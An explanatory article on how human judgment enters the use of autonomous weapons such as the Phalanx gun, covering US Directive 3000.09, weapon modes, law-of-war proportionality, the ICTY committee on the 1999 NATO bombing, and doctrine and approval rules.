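# Human judgment in the deployment of autonomous weapons: doctrine, training and the authorisation of weapon modes

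## What an autonomous weapon does and what people decide about it

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has activated it. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last few kilometres before they reach a ship. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea (U.S. Navy, *MK 15*, 2021), so autonomous weapons long predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Some future ones will not use AI either, according to a US defence official quoted in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

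Autonomous weapons have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, although states have discussed them for more than a decade. In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva gave government experts two more years to work on an international instrument, which may or may not be binding, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported.

Activating an autonomous weapon is one of several decisions people make about it before it attacks. Before a Phalanx fires, engineers have fixed what it will treat as a threat, lawyers have reviewed it, officials have released it to the fleet, a commander has authorised its use and an operator has set it running. People exercise most of their judgment about an attack by such a weapon in these earlier decisions, some of them made years before the target existed.

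### Three kinds of weapon, and what a mode is

The United States has had its own definitions since 2012. The current public text is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

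Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends on the meaning of "select". To select is to identify an individual target or a specific group for engagement, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft or one formation of tanks. A general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not count. So a pilot who launches a missile at four bombers on the radar screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon. A commander who sends out an aircraft to find and attack any bomber of that model is using an autonomous one, even though the commander has clearly specified what to attack.

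The semi-autonomous category is broad. Such a weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator chooses the target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in front of the seeker when it switches on. Their classification therefore depends on what the crew does, because the same missile fired into a crowded sky without those procedures would select its own target.

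Whether these lines are still in the right place is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon system. Under the present wording, software that proposes a target and waits for an operator to select it counts as semi-autonomous, however much of the analysis it has done. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a rewrite. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days. None seems to have become public by early December.

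Many weapons have more than one mode, a setting that fixes which steps the weapon performs itself and which wait for a person. The Phalanx has two main ones. In automatic mode, its program determines which contact is a threat, fires, and checks whether the target has been destroyed. An override lets the operator break off the engagement, so in this mode the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In manual mode, the program does the same work up to the point of firing, then shows a "recommend fire" signal and waits for the operator to shoot, so the gun behaves like a semi-autonomous weapon. Patriot and Aegis, two larger air-defence systems, have modes of their own. A weapon with both kinds of mode counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive, because the category follows from what the weapon can do. The mode selected determines which steps it will perform itself in a given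 engagement.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an anti-ship missile is flying low towards a destroyer whose Phalanx is in automatic mode.

The gun's search radar first sweeps the area and measures the range, bearing, speed, heading and altitude of whatever it detects. By then, people have decided to bring the ship into these waters and judged the danger high enough to switch the gun on and have it search. They can also underestimate the danger and leave the gun inactive when it is needed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose crew expected no attack and had left the Phalanx in standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

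The computer then classifies each contact using a short list of criteria, which by public accounts are all about motion: whether the contact is getting closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum. It discards any contact that fails. The gun reportedly takes no input from the electronic systems that tell friend from foe, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong course at the wrong speed could meet the criteria. Engineers chose the criteria long ago, but operators can adjust the speed limits within the range that the engineers left open. The current version of the gun, Block 1B, also has control stations where operators can view and identify a contact before an engagement, according to the manufacturer's page, RTX's *Last line of defense*, but in automatic mode the sequence continues whether or not they do so.

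Selection follows almost at once. At roughly 4.5 nautical miles, the mount swings round and a second antenna, with a much narrower view, takes over the track. The missile is now a target, though no person has picked it out. When the gun went into automatic, the commander and the operator accepted in advance that it may fire on anything that meets the criteria for as long as that mode is on.

The gun fires at about one nautical mile, when the computed chance of a hit is best. Automatic mode exists because there is so little time to respond. A missile at nine-tenths of the speed of sound travels from the handover to the firing point in about 21 seconds and reaches the ship six seconds later. At twice the speed of sound, it reaches the firing point in about ten seconds and the ship about three seconds later. By the U.S. Navy's figures, the Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second at such targets and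 would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. An operator can still override it, but only if they notice and understand a problem in the seconds available.

In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett was steaming two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri, which had launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to decoy missiles. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a quick burst at the chaff. Nobody stopped it, and about four rounds struck Missouri without hurting anyone. The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the firing to a malfunction but gives no cause, so the episode is poor evidence about the criteria for firing. It does show that a right to override is of little use against a burst that short.

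In the last step, assessment, the radar follows the outgoing rounds, the computer corrects the aim, and the program then tests whether the target is still a threat. Engineers set the criteria for this test, and the crew decides whether to leave the gun on afterwards. In a 1989 exercise off the US east coast, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

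### The human decisions, in order

On the human side, the same sequence starts much earlier and involves many more people. The table follows US practice; other countries divide the work differently.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The military department that develops the weapon, with its engineers | Which steps the weapon can perform, on what criteria, and what the operator can see and stop |
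| Legal review | Lawyers for the military department; the Pentagon's General Counsel joins in for weapons that need senior approval | Whether the weapon is consistent with the law, above all the law of war |
| Fielding | The department's usual acquisition officials; for some autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether forces may have it for real operations, and for what kind of use |
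| Mission limits | The regional or functional combatant commander, and commanders below | The employment framework: targets, area, duration and constraints for one mission |
| Mode | A commander with the authority to do so | Which steps wait for a person at this place and time |
| Activation | The operator, on the commander's authority | The moment from which the weapon may act |
| Supervision | The supervisor, with the operator at the console | Whether what is happening still matches what the commander meant |
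| Stopping | The supervisor or the operator | Whether to break off |

Another decision is whether operators have had the training to use the weapon with judgment. The military departments certify this, and without their certificate nobody is qualified to make the decisions in the lower half of the table.

People further down the table know more about the engagement but have less time to decide. Designers and lawyers have months or years, but they have to imagine the battle. The supervisor can see the actual contact on the screen and may have ten seconds. A commander setting mission limits has hours or days and a fair idea of who is in the area. This is probably the last point at which anyone can consider a fast engagement without being rushed.

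Each decision also limits what people can decide later. A combatant commander may use a weapon more narrowly than officials in Washington allowed, but the Department of Defense's directive requires specific approval to use an autonomous weapon in ways its existing approval doesn't cover. An approval can also carry over from one deployment to the next. In October 2026 the department issued a memorandum to speed up the fielding of weapons against drones, and the St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the announcement as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under that version, the services would not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change created a new risk, and legal reviews would generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers had the necessary information. The department issued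 a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Sharing reviews avoids much duplicated work, but a commander may then be relying on a judgment that other people made about another place, and has to know whether the two places are similar enough.

Not every row of the table applies to every weapon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, describes a future air-to-air missile that searches for its target with computer vision and that nobody can recall after launch. For such a missile, the supervision and stopping rows are empty, and the launch is the last human decision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) adds the rule of thumb that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see such a weapon working well without weakening human accountability. Enemy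 bombers in a war zone are a fairly clean case. An uncrewed tank would meet far more kinds of object and situation, and Horowitz expects it to need tighter missions and closer human oversight. The people in the table's upper rows can settle nearly everything about a clean case, but not about fighting in a street.

### Three rules the decisions must satisfy

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules matter most for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attackers anticipate. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing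 another time or weapon, or calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake.

These duties fall on people. The gun takes no measurement that corresponds to "civilian" or "excessive". A Phalanx engagement that respects distinction does so because somebody judged that, in those waters on that day, only a weapon would approach the ship in the way the criteria describe. Near a busy air route, the same settings might be indefensible. Proportionality also depends on location. Rounds that miss on the open ocean fall into water, but when the US Army used a land version of the gun to protect sites in and around Baghdad from 2005, commanders had to consider where the rounds would come down.

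All this has to happen even though the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where, as Anews points out. A commander therefore has to weigh the whole range of attacks that the settings permit, rather than a single attack. Shrinking that range, with a smaller area, a shorter period or a narrower class of target, is itself a precaution, and often the most useful one available. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that this is enough in general. It has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes the rules protecting civilians hard to keep. This objection is strongest for the upper rows of the table, where most is left to chance, and much weaker for a gun that shoots at missiles over the sea.

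### In, on or out of the loop

Public debate usually classifies these weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle from detection to firing. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for a person before each engagement, "on the loop" if it goes ahead unless a person stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after activation. The three phrases correspond roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons, and autonomous weapons without supervision.

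This describes a weapon in a given mode well enough, but it leaves out most of the human judgment in the table, because people set limits, authorise modes and make the decisions above these before the cycle starts. Horowitz's missile is "out of the loop" from launch, but a commander has authorised the use of force and a person has chosen to fire. The same is true of today's radar-guided missiles, which few people would describe as free of human control.

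The phrase "in the loop" also does not indicate how good the decision was. An operator who presses the button three seconds after a "recommend fire" signal is in the loop. So was the gunnery officer of the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri in 1996, when the ship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target during an exercise. Investigators concluded that the officer had ordered fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement zone. Both of the aircraft's crew members ejected safely.

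People also mean different things by "the loop". In June 2026 NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, described a revised US targeting doctrine in which "human in the loop" refers to systems where a human initiates the action. In the same report a Pentagon official promised that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Under the doctrine's definition, that promise would rule out a Phalanx in automatic mode. The promise makes sense only if the loop is the larger one of planning and command, in which a person authorised the gun.

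Horowitz would drop the "loop" vocabulary and speak of human judgment and responsibility. The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", and Horowitz writes that the omission was deliberate. The argument that the loop terms cause confusion is convincing, though Horowitz has a stake in the directive's text. But some person authorises the use of every weapon, from a rifle to an autonomous aircraft, so saying that a human is responsible can't distinguish a careful authorisation from a careless one. The loop terms at least indicate whether anybody could still have stopped the shot.

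## Why two competent commanders can judge the same attack differently

Two careful commanders can see the same information and reach opposite decisions about whether to fire, partly because the decision involves three judgments that people easily confuse. First, the commander must estimate the facts, such as whether a radar contact is hostile, how many civilians are near the target, and what destroying it would achieve. Second, the commander must weigh values, above all how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military gain. Third, the commander must decide how much uncertainty to accept, which means how sure to be before firing and how long to keep checking.

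### One radar contact, three ways to disagree

Suppose a contact is closing on a warship and does not answer the radio. It is either a hostile aircraft or an airliner, and two commanders agree that a hostile aircraft is nine times as likely as an airliner to behave this way. To judge how likely the contact is to be hostile, they also need a starting estimate of how common hostile aircraft are in the area. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by nine. A commander who starts at even odds ends up 90% sure that the contact is hostile, while one who starts at a 10% chance ends up 50% sure, even though both read the screen correctly. Sharing intelligence would close some of the gap, but starting estimates also come from experience, which is harder to share. The crew of the USS Stark expected no attack in 1987, and their starting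 estimate was far too low.

The two commanders can agree that the contact is 90% likely to be hostile and still make different decisions. Firing has the lower expected harm when *p*, the probability that the contact is hostile, is greater than *F* / (*F* + *H*), where *F* is the harm of firing on an airliner and *H* is the harm of holding fire against an attacker. A commander who thinks that shooting down an airliner is four times as bad as letting an attacker through should fire at anything above 80%. One who thinks it is twenty times as bad should fire only above about 95%. At 90%, the first fires and the second doesn't, because they disagree about the relative harms, which a better radar picture can't settle.

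Commanders with identical values have the same threshold in this arithmetic, but they can still disagree about whether to wait, which is usually also an option. Another ten seconds might reveal what the contact is, or might use up the time in which the ship's weapons can hit it, and commanders can disagree about which is more likely. The 90% is also a rough figure. Some commanders will want a margin for error on top of it, and others will think that adding one is too dangerous.

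A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a target that a partner country's AI system has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. Even if that number is accurate, it is only a factual estimate, and someone still has to decide whether 0.94 is enough for this target, with these people nearby. The commander radios the legal officer to ask whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. According to the article, American, British and NATO policies describe the human role differently but share one legal test, that of the reasonable commander.

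### The NATO bombing and the bridge at Grdelica

In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. NATO aircraft had released 23,614 munitions, and about 500 civilians had died. The committee recommended against an investigation. Its report still helps explain why proportionality is hard to apply.

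The committee began with two easy cases. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, and an attack on an ammunition dump should not be forbidden merely because a farmer is ploughing nearby. Between these extremes, commanders have to compare unlike things. The committee listed the questions that remain open: how much value to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to count as either, over what period and area to count it, and how much danger commanders' own forces must accept to spare civilians. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same answers, and that military commanders with different doctrinal backgrounds, combat experience or national military histories would not always agree in close cases. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases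 that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

The committee offered no study of commanders to support this opinion, and RFE/RL reported that it acknowledged not having spoken to those who directed or carried out the bombing. But one of the incidents it reviewed is better evidence than the remark.

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia while a passenger train was crossing. Two bombs struck the train, and at least ten people died. Part of the dispute that followed was about facts. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the airman guiding the first bomb noticed the train less than a second before impact. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who submitted a technical report on NATO's cockpit video, argued that there had been considerably more time and that the crew had deliberately aimed at the train. The committee examined the same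 frames and thought they could equally show that the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout and that the train came into view only when the bomb was already in flight. It estimated that even on Wenz's timing, the airman probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

The airman now knew that the first bomb had hit a train, but the bridge was still standing, so he aimed the second bomb at its other end. The bridge was only about 50 metres long by Wenz's estimate. Smoke and cloud hid the bridge, the train had slid forward, and the bomb hit parts of the train. The committee could not agree on whether this was reckless, although its members had the same record, applied the same law and had far more time than the aircrew. Recklessness concerns the risks a person knowingly takes, so they presumably disagreed about how much risk of hitting the train again was justified to destroy the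 bridge. They did agree that the prosecutor should not investigate.

The law leaves room for such differences. The committee called the duty to check targets "high but not absolute", and commanders and aircrew have some discretion over which available means to use. For part of the campaign, NATO kept its aircraft out of reach of air defences by flying above 15,000 feet, where crews might not be able to verify a target by eye. The committee accepted this because modern sensors had allowed crews to tell military from civilian objects in the vast majority of cases. A commander who gave less weight to the danger to aircrew might have sent them lower.

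### The reasonable commander

The committee proposed that, when people disagree about value, the weights should be those of the "reasonable military commander". Henderson and Reece (2021) point out in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law* that the treaty article on proportionality does not contain this phrase. The treaty puts the duty on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Others use the standard of the reasonable commander to judge whether those people fulfilled it.

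An investigator who applies the test asks whether a reasonable person, making reasonable use of the information available when the commander decided, would have expected the attack to cause excessive harm to civilians. A post on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog describes the test this way and adds that commanders have a great deal of discretion.

The reasonable-commander test is partly subjective because it starts from the information, time and pressure that a particular commander faced. It is partly objective because an honest belief is not enough. Suppose a commander bombs a building that turns out to be full of families. The commander may well pass the test if careful surveillance had suggested that the building was empty. An honest belief that it was empty is no defence, however, if the commander ignored a report of children inside. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just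 War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's terms for the underlying distinction. The test is evidence-relative because it depends on what the commander had reason to believe, whereas a fact-relative judgment depends on what actually happened.

How the two elements combine is disputed. Wright (2012) reviews the law and the commentaries and concludes that nobody can define "excessive". The review also finds scholars split over whether the standard is the commander's own judgment, that of an objective reasonable commander, or some mixture. Another Völkerrechtsblog post describes the practice of states and courts as inconsistent. It says that a purely objective standard has never been accepted in air warfare because it would put too heavy a burden on pilots and expose them to more danger. The post argues that this reason does not apply when no pilot is at risk,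 so autonomous weapons should meet at least the reasonable-commander standard. The point about risk to aircrew is sensible, but it does not settle how to weigh civilian lives against a target such as a bridge.

On questions of value, the test therefore accepts a range of answers, so two commanders can make opposite decisions about the same attack and both pass. Criminal law allows even more room, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive. The ICTY committee took that word to limit criminal responsibility to obvious cases.

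Judges also disagree about whether an attack was proportionate. Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the Old Bridge of Mostar in 1993, during the war in Bosnia. The ICTY's trial judges found that the opposing army had depended on the bridge for combat and supplies, and that its loss had made food and medicine scarcer for the city's Muslim population and affected that population deeply. A majority held the harm disproportionate, and one judge dissented. Henderson and Reece think the majority was wrong. They argue that only expected deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects count, so stress and inconvenience should have been excluded, and that the judges had not identified any deaths that would follow from the shortages. The appeal judges decided the point on other grounds and did not rule on proportionality. Much of this disagreement is about what to count, a question the committee had listed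 as open seventeen years before the appeal.

### An experiment with officers and scholars

The committee could only surmise that experienced people would disagree. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable Protection* by surveying 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

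The researchers used three criteria to assess whether the judgments were reliable. Convergence means that experts give similar answers. Sensitivity means that answers change when something relevant changes, such as the value of the target. Robustness means that irrelevant features and biases have little effect. The academics and the officers did well on sensitivity, and the general public did not. But neither the academics nor the officers converged to a reasonable degree.

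Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the problem to the Israel Democracy Institute as a missing coefficient. In symbols, the permitted number of civilian deaths is *N* = *k* × *V*, where *V* is the military value of the target and *k* converts that value into a number of deaths. Experts agree that *N* should rise with *V*, so they pass the sensitivity test, but they disagree on *k*, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan says nobody can state what it should be. They may also disagree on *V*, since military value is a matter of judgment.

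Officers and academics alike understood the principle but could not agree on how to apply it, and nationality made a large difference within both groups. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. This fits the committee's remark about national military histories, but the survey can't show which part of an officer's background is responsible, because it compared only these two forces, which differ in doctrine, in the wars they have fought and in much else. The officers were also judging imagined attacks, before 2020, so their answers are weak evidence of what either force does in a real war.

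The lack of convergence may also make disagreement look more common than it is in practice. Commanders seldom have to name the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths; they usually have to decide whether to approve a particular strike. If one officer's limit for a certain target is five civilian deaths and another's is twenty, both would approve a strike expected to kill two and refuse one expected to kill fifty. They would disagree only about strikes expected to kill more than five but no more than twenty. Commanders with widely different limits could therefore agree on most attacks, if most attacks fall well outside the range between their limits. The experiment did not measure how many do.

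### Does disagreement mean that software cannot decide?

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that judging proportionality requires a human mind. Heller (2023), a legal scholar who rejects most of their case, quotes two of them. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that lives and military objectives have no fixed values, and that the moral decisions made in judging proportionality partly create those values. Jarna Petman, an international lawyer, argues that the weighing is subjective and can only be done case by case. If competent commanders disagree even when they have the same facts, a programmer has no agreed answer to copy, so it seems that nobody should hand the judgment to a machine.

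Heller replies to critics of autonomous weapons that human commanders have no agreed answer to reach either. Soldiers must make the same ambiguous comparison, often while tired and frightened, and armed forces simply assume that they can. The critics therefore need at least one further premise to get from disagreement to a ban on delegating the decision to machines.

They could add that people handle close cases better than machines do. This is difficult to test when there is no agreed correct answer, which is also a problem for Heller. Heller (2025), *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state shows that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. The comparison makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether a child's gun is a toy, because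 one can count mistakes. For a close proportionality case, one would first have to choose whose judgment the weapon should match, the American officers' or the Israelis'. A state could show at most that its weapon stays within the range that reasonable commanders would accept.

The critics could instead add the moral premise that a person must make the decision to use force, however well a machine might do it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars critical of these weapons, takes this position openly. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* describes it as a new principle that the group declared without claiming to have proved it from law, philosophy or science. Anyone who accepts the principle would have to oppose delegating the decision even if every commander gave the same answer, so the evidence of disagreement adds little to their case.

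A more modest argument from this disagreement is that if reasonable people differ about how much harm is acceptable, the choice is not a technical one, and engineers should not make it unnoticed while tuning a program. Someone with the authority to make it should do so and answer for it. This seems right, but a commander could make that choice before switching the weapon on, by accepting the range of likely harm, rather than at the moment of attack. Anyone who insists on a later decision has to show that the commander could not have foreseen the relevant facts.

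Whether that is so depends on the situation. Heller accepts that some situations call for human understanding, such as when children play with realistic toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. Heller also points out that proportionality is easy to judge in some attacks, such as missile defence or a strike on a submarine far from civilians. Between these extremes, military advantage may be the hardest part to settle in advance, since the value of a bridge can change overnight. Michael Schmitt, a lawyer who supports the use of autonomous weapons, wrote in 2013 that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future. Advances in technology may make that forecast out of date, but the assessment will still depend on a changing campaign, whoever or whatever makes it.

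### Does disagreement favour fixed rules?

If the protection of a village depends on which officer is on duty, a force could instead decide once how much harm is acceptable, write that limit down and apply it to every officer, in software where possible. De Wijze and colleagues give this view some support when they conclude that their findings cast doubt on the protection civilians receive even from forces that try to obey the law.

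This works only if someone can first write the rule. Elliot Winter, a legal scholar whom Heller discusses, proposes comparing the number of lives an attack would take with the number it would save. This may work for a strike that would stop a rocket team firing at a town, but it works badly in an example from Jeroen van den Boogaard, another legal scholar, in which the attack would wreck vital civilian infrastructure to destroy one tank with four soldiers. Petman thinks the whole enterprise is mistaken and mocks the kind of table it might lead to, with one civilian per combatant, two per unit commander and three per tank.

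A rule would make commanders' decisions more consistent, but it could still set the wrong limit. Suppose there is a right limit *L* for some type of attack, and commanders' own limits vary around an average *m* with variance *s*². Their average squared error is then (*m* − *L*)² + *s*². A rule set at *m* removes *s*², the part due to inconsistency, but leaves (*m* − *L*)² in every attack. American and Israeli officers gave different answers, so a rule based on one force's average would differ from a rule based on the other's, and at most one could equal *L*. If no right limit exists, the only argument for the rule is equal treatment. That is still a reason to have one, but the people who write it then need a legitimate claim to choose for everyone else, and they will disagree for the same reasons as commanders.

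Finally, the rule has to suit the attacks it covers. A single number for all attacks will permit some that an attentive commander would have refused. Fixed values are therefore easiest to defend in settings where attacks are alike, which are mostly the settings where delegation is least controversial.

Several writers would specify the procedure instead of the number. Wright argues for institutional mechanisms to assess what is excessive. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the experiment that attention should go to the process before an attack and the investigation after it. The article in The Cove suggests requiring a second person to approve an AI-recommended strike if the estimated civilian harm passes a set threshold. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to *Unreliable Protection*, turns to virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character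 would do. None of these proposals produces a value for *k*, but they determine who chooses it, with what help, and whether anyone checks the choice.

An autonomous weapon's firing criteria also determine in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable. The Phalanx's speed limits are a crude example, since a wider range covers more missiles but also more harmless aircraft. A commander can refuse to use the automatic mode where the criteria are too loose for the local traffic, but only if someone has explained what kinds of traffic would meet them.

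## How doctrine frames the decision

Armed forces partly settle in advance how sure commanders must be before firing and how much civilian harm they may accept. They do this in documents ranging from national policy to a page of instructions beside a console.

National policy gives the most general direction on how autonomous weapons may be used. Doctrine turns that policy into written principles for how a force fights and uses its weapons. American commanders normally follow doctrine but may depart from it when the situation demands. Tactics, techniques and procedures are more concrete and cover details such as who watches which screen, what the crew checks before switching a weapon to automatic, and what the supervisor calls out to stop it. Rules of engagement are orders stating when and against whom force may be used. Finally, the employment framework is the set of limits a commander places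 on one mission.

A hypothetical destroyer armed with a Phalanx gun escorts merchant ships through a strait that helicopters cross all day. Policy requires that the weapon leave room for human judgment. Naval doctrine treats the gun as the last layer of defence, for missiles that the ship's other weapons have missed. Procedures require the crew to locate friendly aircraft before selecting automatic mode. The rules of engagement allow fire against an actual or imminent attack. For this passage, the commander permits automatic mode only during the two hours in the narrowest stretch, while the ship's own helicopter is on deck, and with the gun's minimum target speed set above any helicopter's top speed. Because so much is settled in advance, the operator has very little left to decide when a fast contact appears.

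Rules of engagement can forbid an attack that the law would allow, and a commander can forbid one that the rules of engagement would allow, but neither can permit what the law forbids. If the procedures don't mention helicopters and the commander doesn't think of them, the operator has to decide how to treat one and may have ten seconds to do so. On ships with the Aegis system, some of these instructions are programmed into software as rules called doctrine statements.

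### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This design standard doesn't require either of them to approve each engagement. A separate rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. A weapon can therefore meet the design standard even if its crew breaks the conduct rule by using it carelessly.

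The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and mines, although mines also attack without anyone picking the target. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not themselves weapons, a gap that CSIS wants to close for targeting software.

Unusually for a policy about equipment, the directive treats doctrine and training almost as components of the weapon. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials check that the design includes the capabilities people will need to exercise judgment. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon's capabilities, displays and controls, doctrine, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment. Under these rules, a weapon that works as designed could still fail the review because its doctrine is inadequate.

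After a weapon is fielded, the military departments must periodically review doctrine, procedures and training so that operators and commanders understand what its autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff develops doctrine for operations that involve several services. Combatant commanders must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training, doctrine and approval. So a commander who has a crew use a weapon in a way they never trained for breaks the policy, even if the rules of engagement permit every shot.

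Displays and controls have to show a trained operator which actions the system will perform and which it leaves to the operator. This is harder when a weapon has several modes, because the operator has a different job in each.

### Limits of time and area

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A missile with no link to its operator can't get that input, so it must break off.

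The directive requires a weapon's search time and area to match the intentions of the people using it, and sets no fixed limits in hours or square kilometres. Somebody therefore has to form those intentions. If a commander never considers how long the weapon should search, there is little to compare its search time with.

A simple model shows why these limits matter. Suppose harmless objects that meet the weapon's firing criteria turn up at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches an area *A* for a time *T* will meet *r* × *A* × *T* of them on average. If they turn up independently, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−*rAT*). If *r* is 0.0001, a weapon that searches 400 square kilometres for five hours will meet 0.2 such objects on average, and the chance of meeting at least one is about 18%. Limiting the search to 100 square kilometres and two hours reduces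 that chance to about 2%.

The figures are invented, and in practice *r* is the least reliable of them. Commanders estimate it from intelligence about local traffic, and the estimate goes out of date. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by four. A shorter mission reduces both the number of objects the weapon meets and the time in which the estimate can become wrong. A smaller area reduces only the number of objects, and may not do even that if the area is busier.

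The directive aims to reduce the chance and the consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, and it rules out reading this as a duty never to engage. Its broad definition of an unintended engagement covers force against the wrong people or objects, and also collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike that hits the right launcher but also destroys the clinic next door may therefore count as an unintended engagement, as one that hits the wrong vehicle would. The directive leaves others to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

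### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that tests included possible enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Before fielding, they also check that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the surroundings, the data or how forces use the weapon.

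Four kinds of weapon skip this review and go through the ordinary acquisition process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel, meaning equipment as opposed to people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by engaging materiel;
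- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The Phalanx fits the second exemption when it protects a crewed ship from missiles. The exemption depends on how the gun is used, so a combatant commander who wanted to use it against vehicles on shore would need specific approval. The department must also document any decision that a weapon is exempt.

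A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Deciding whether they differ "substantially" takes judgment, and the question will come up often with software that engineers update every few weeks. Many small updates could together make a weapon very different from the one officials approved, even if no single update looked substantial.

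In cases of urgent military need, the Vice Chairman or any of the under secretaries involved can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. The general standard on human judgment and the separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply, but the waiver removes the point at which somebody outside the programme would check whether the weapon meets that standard, when the pressure to overlook a problem is greatest.

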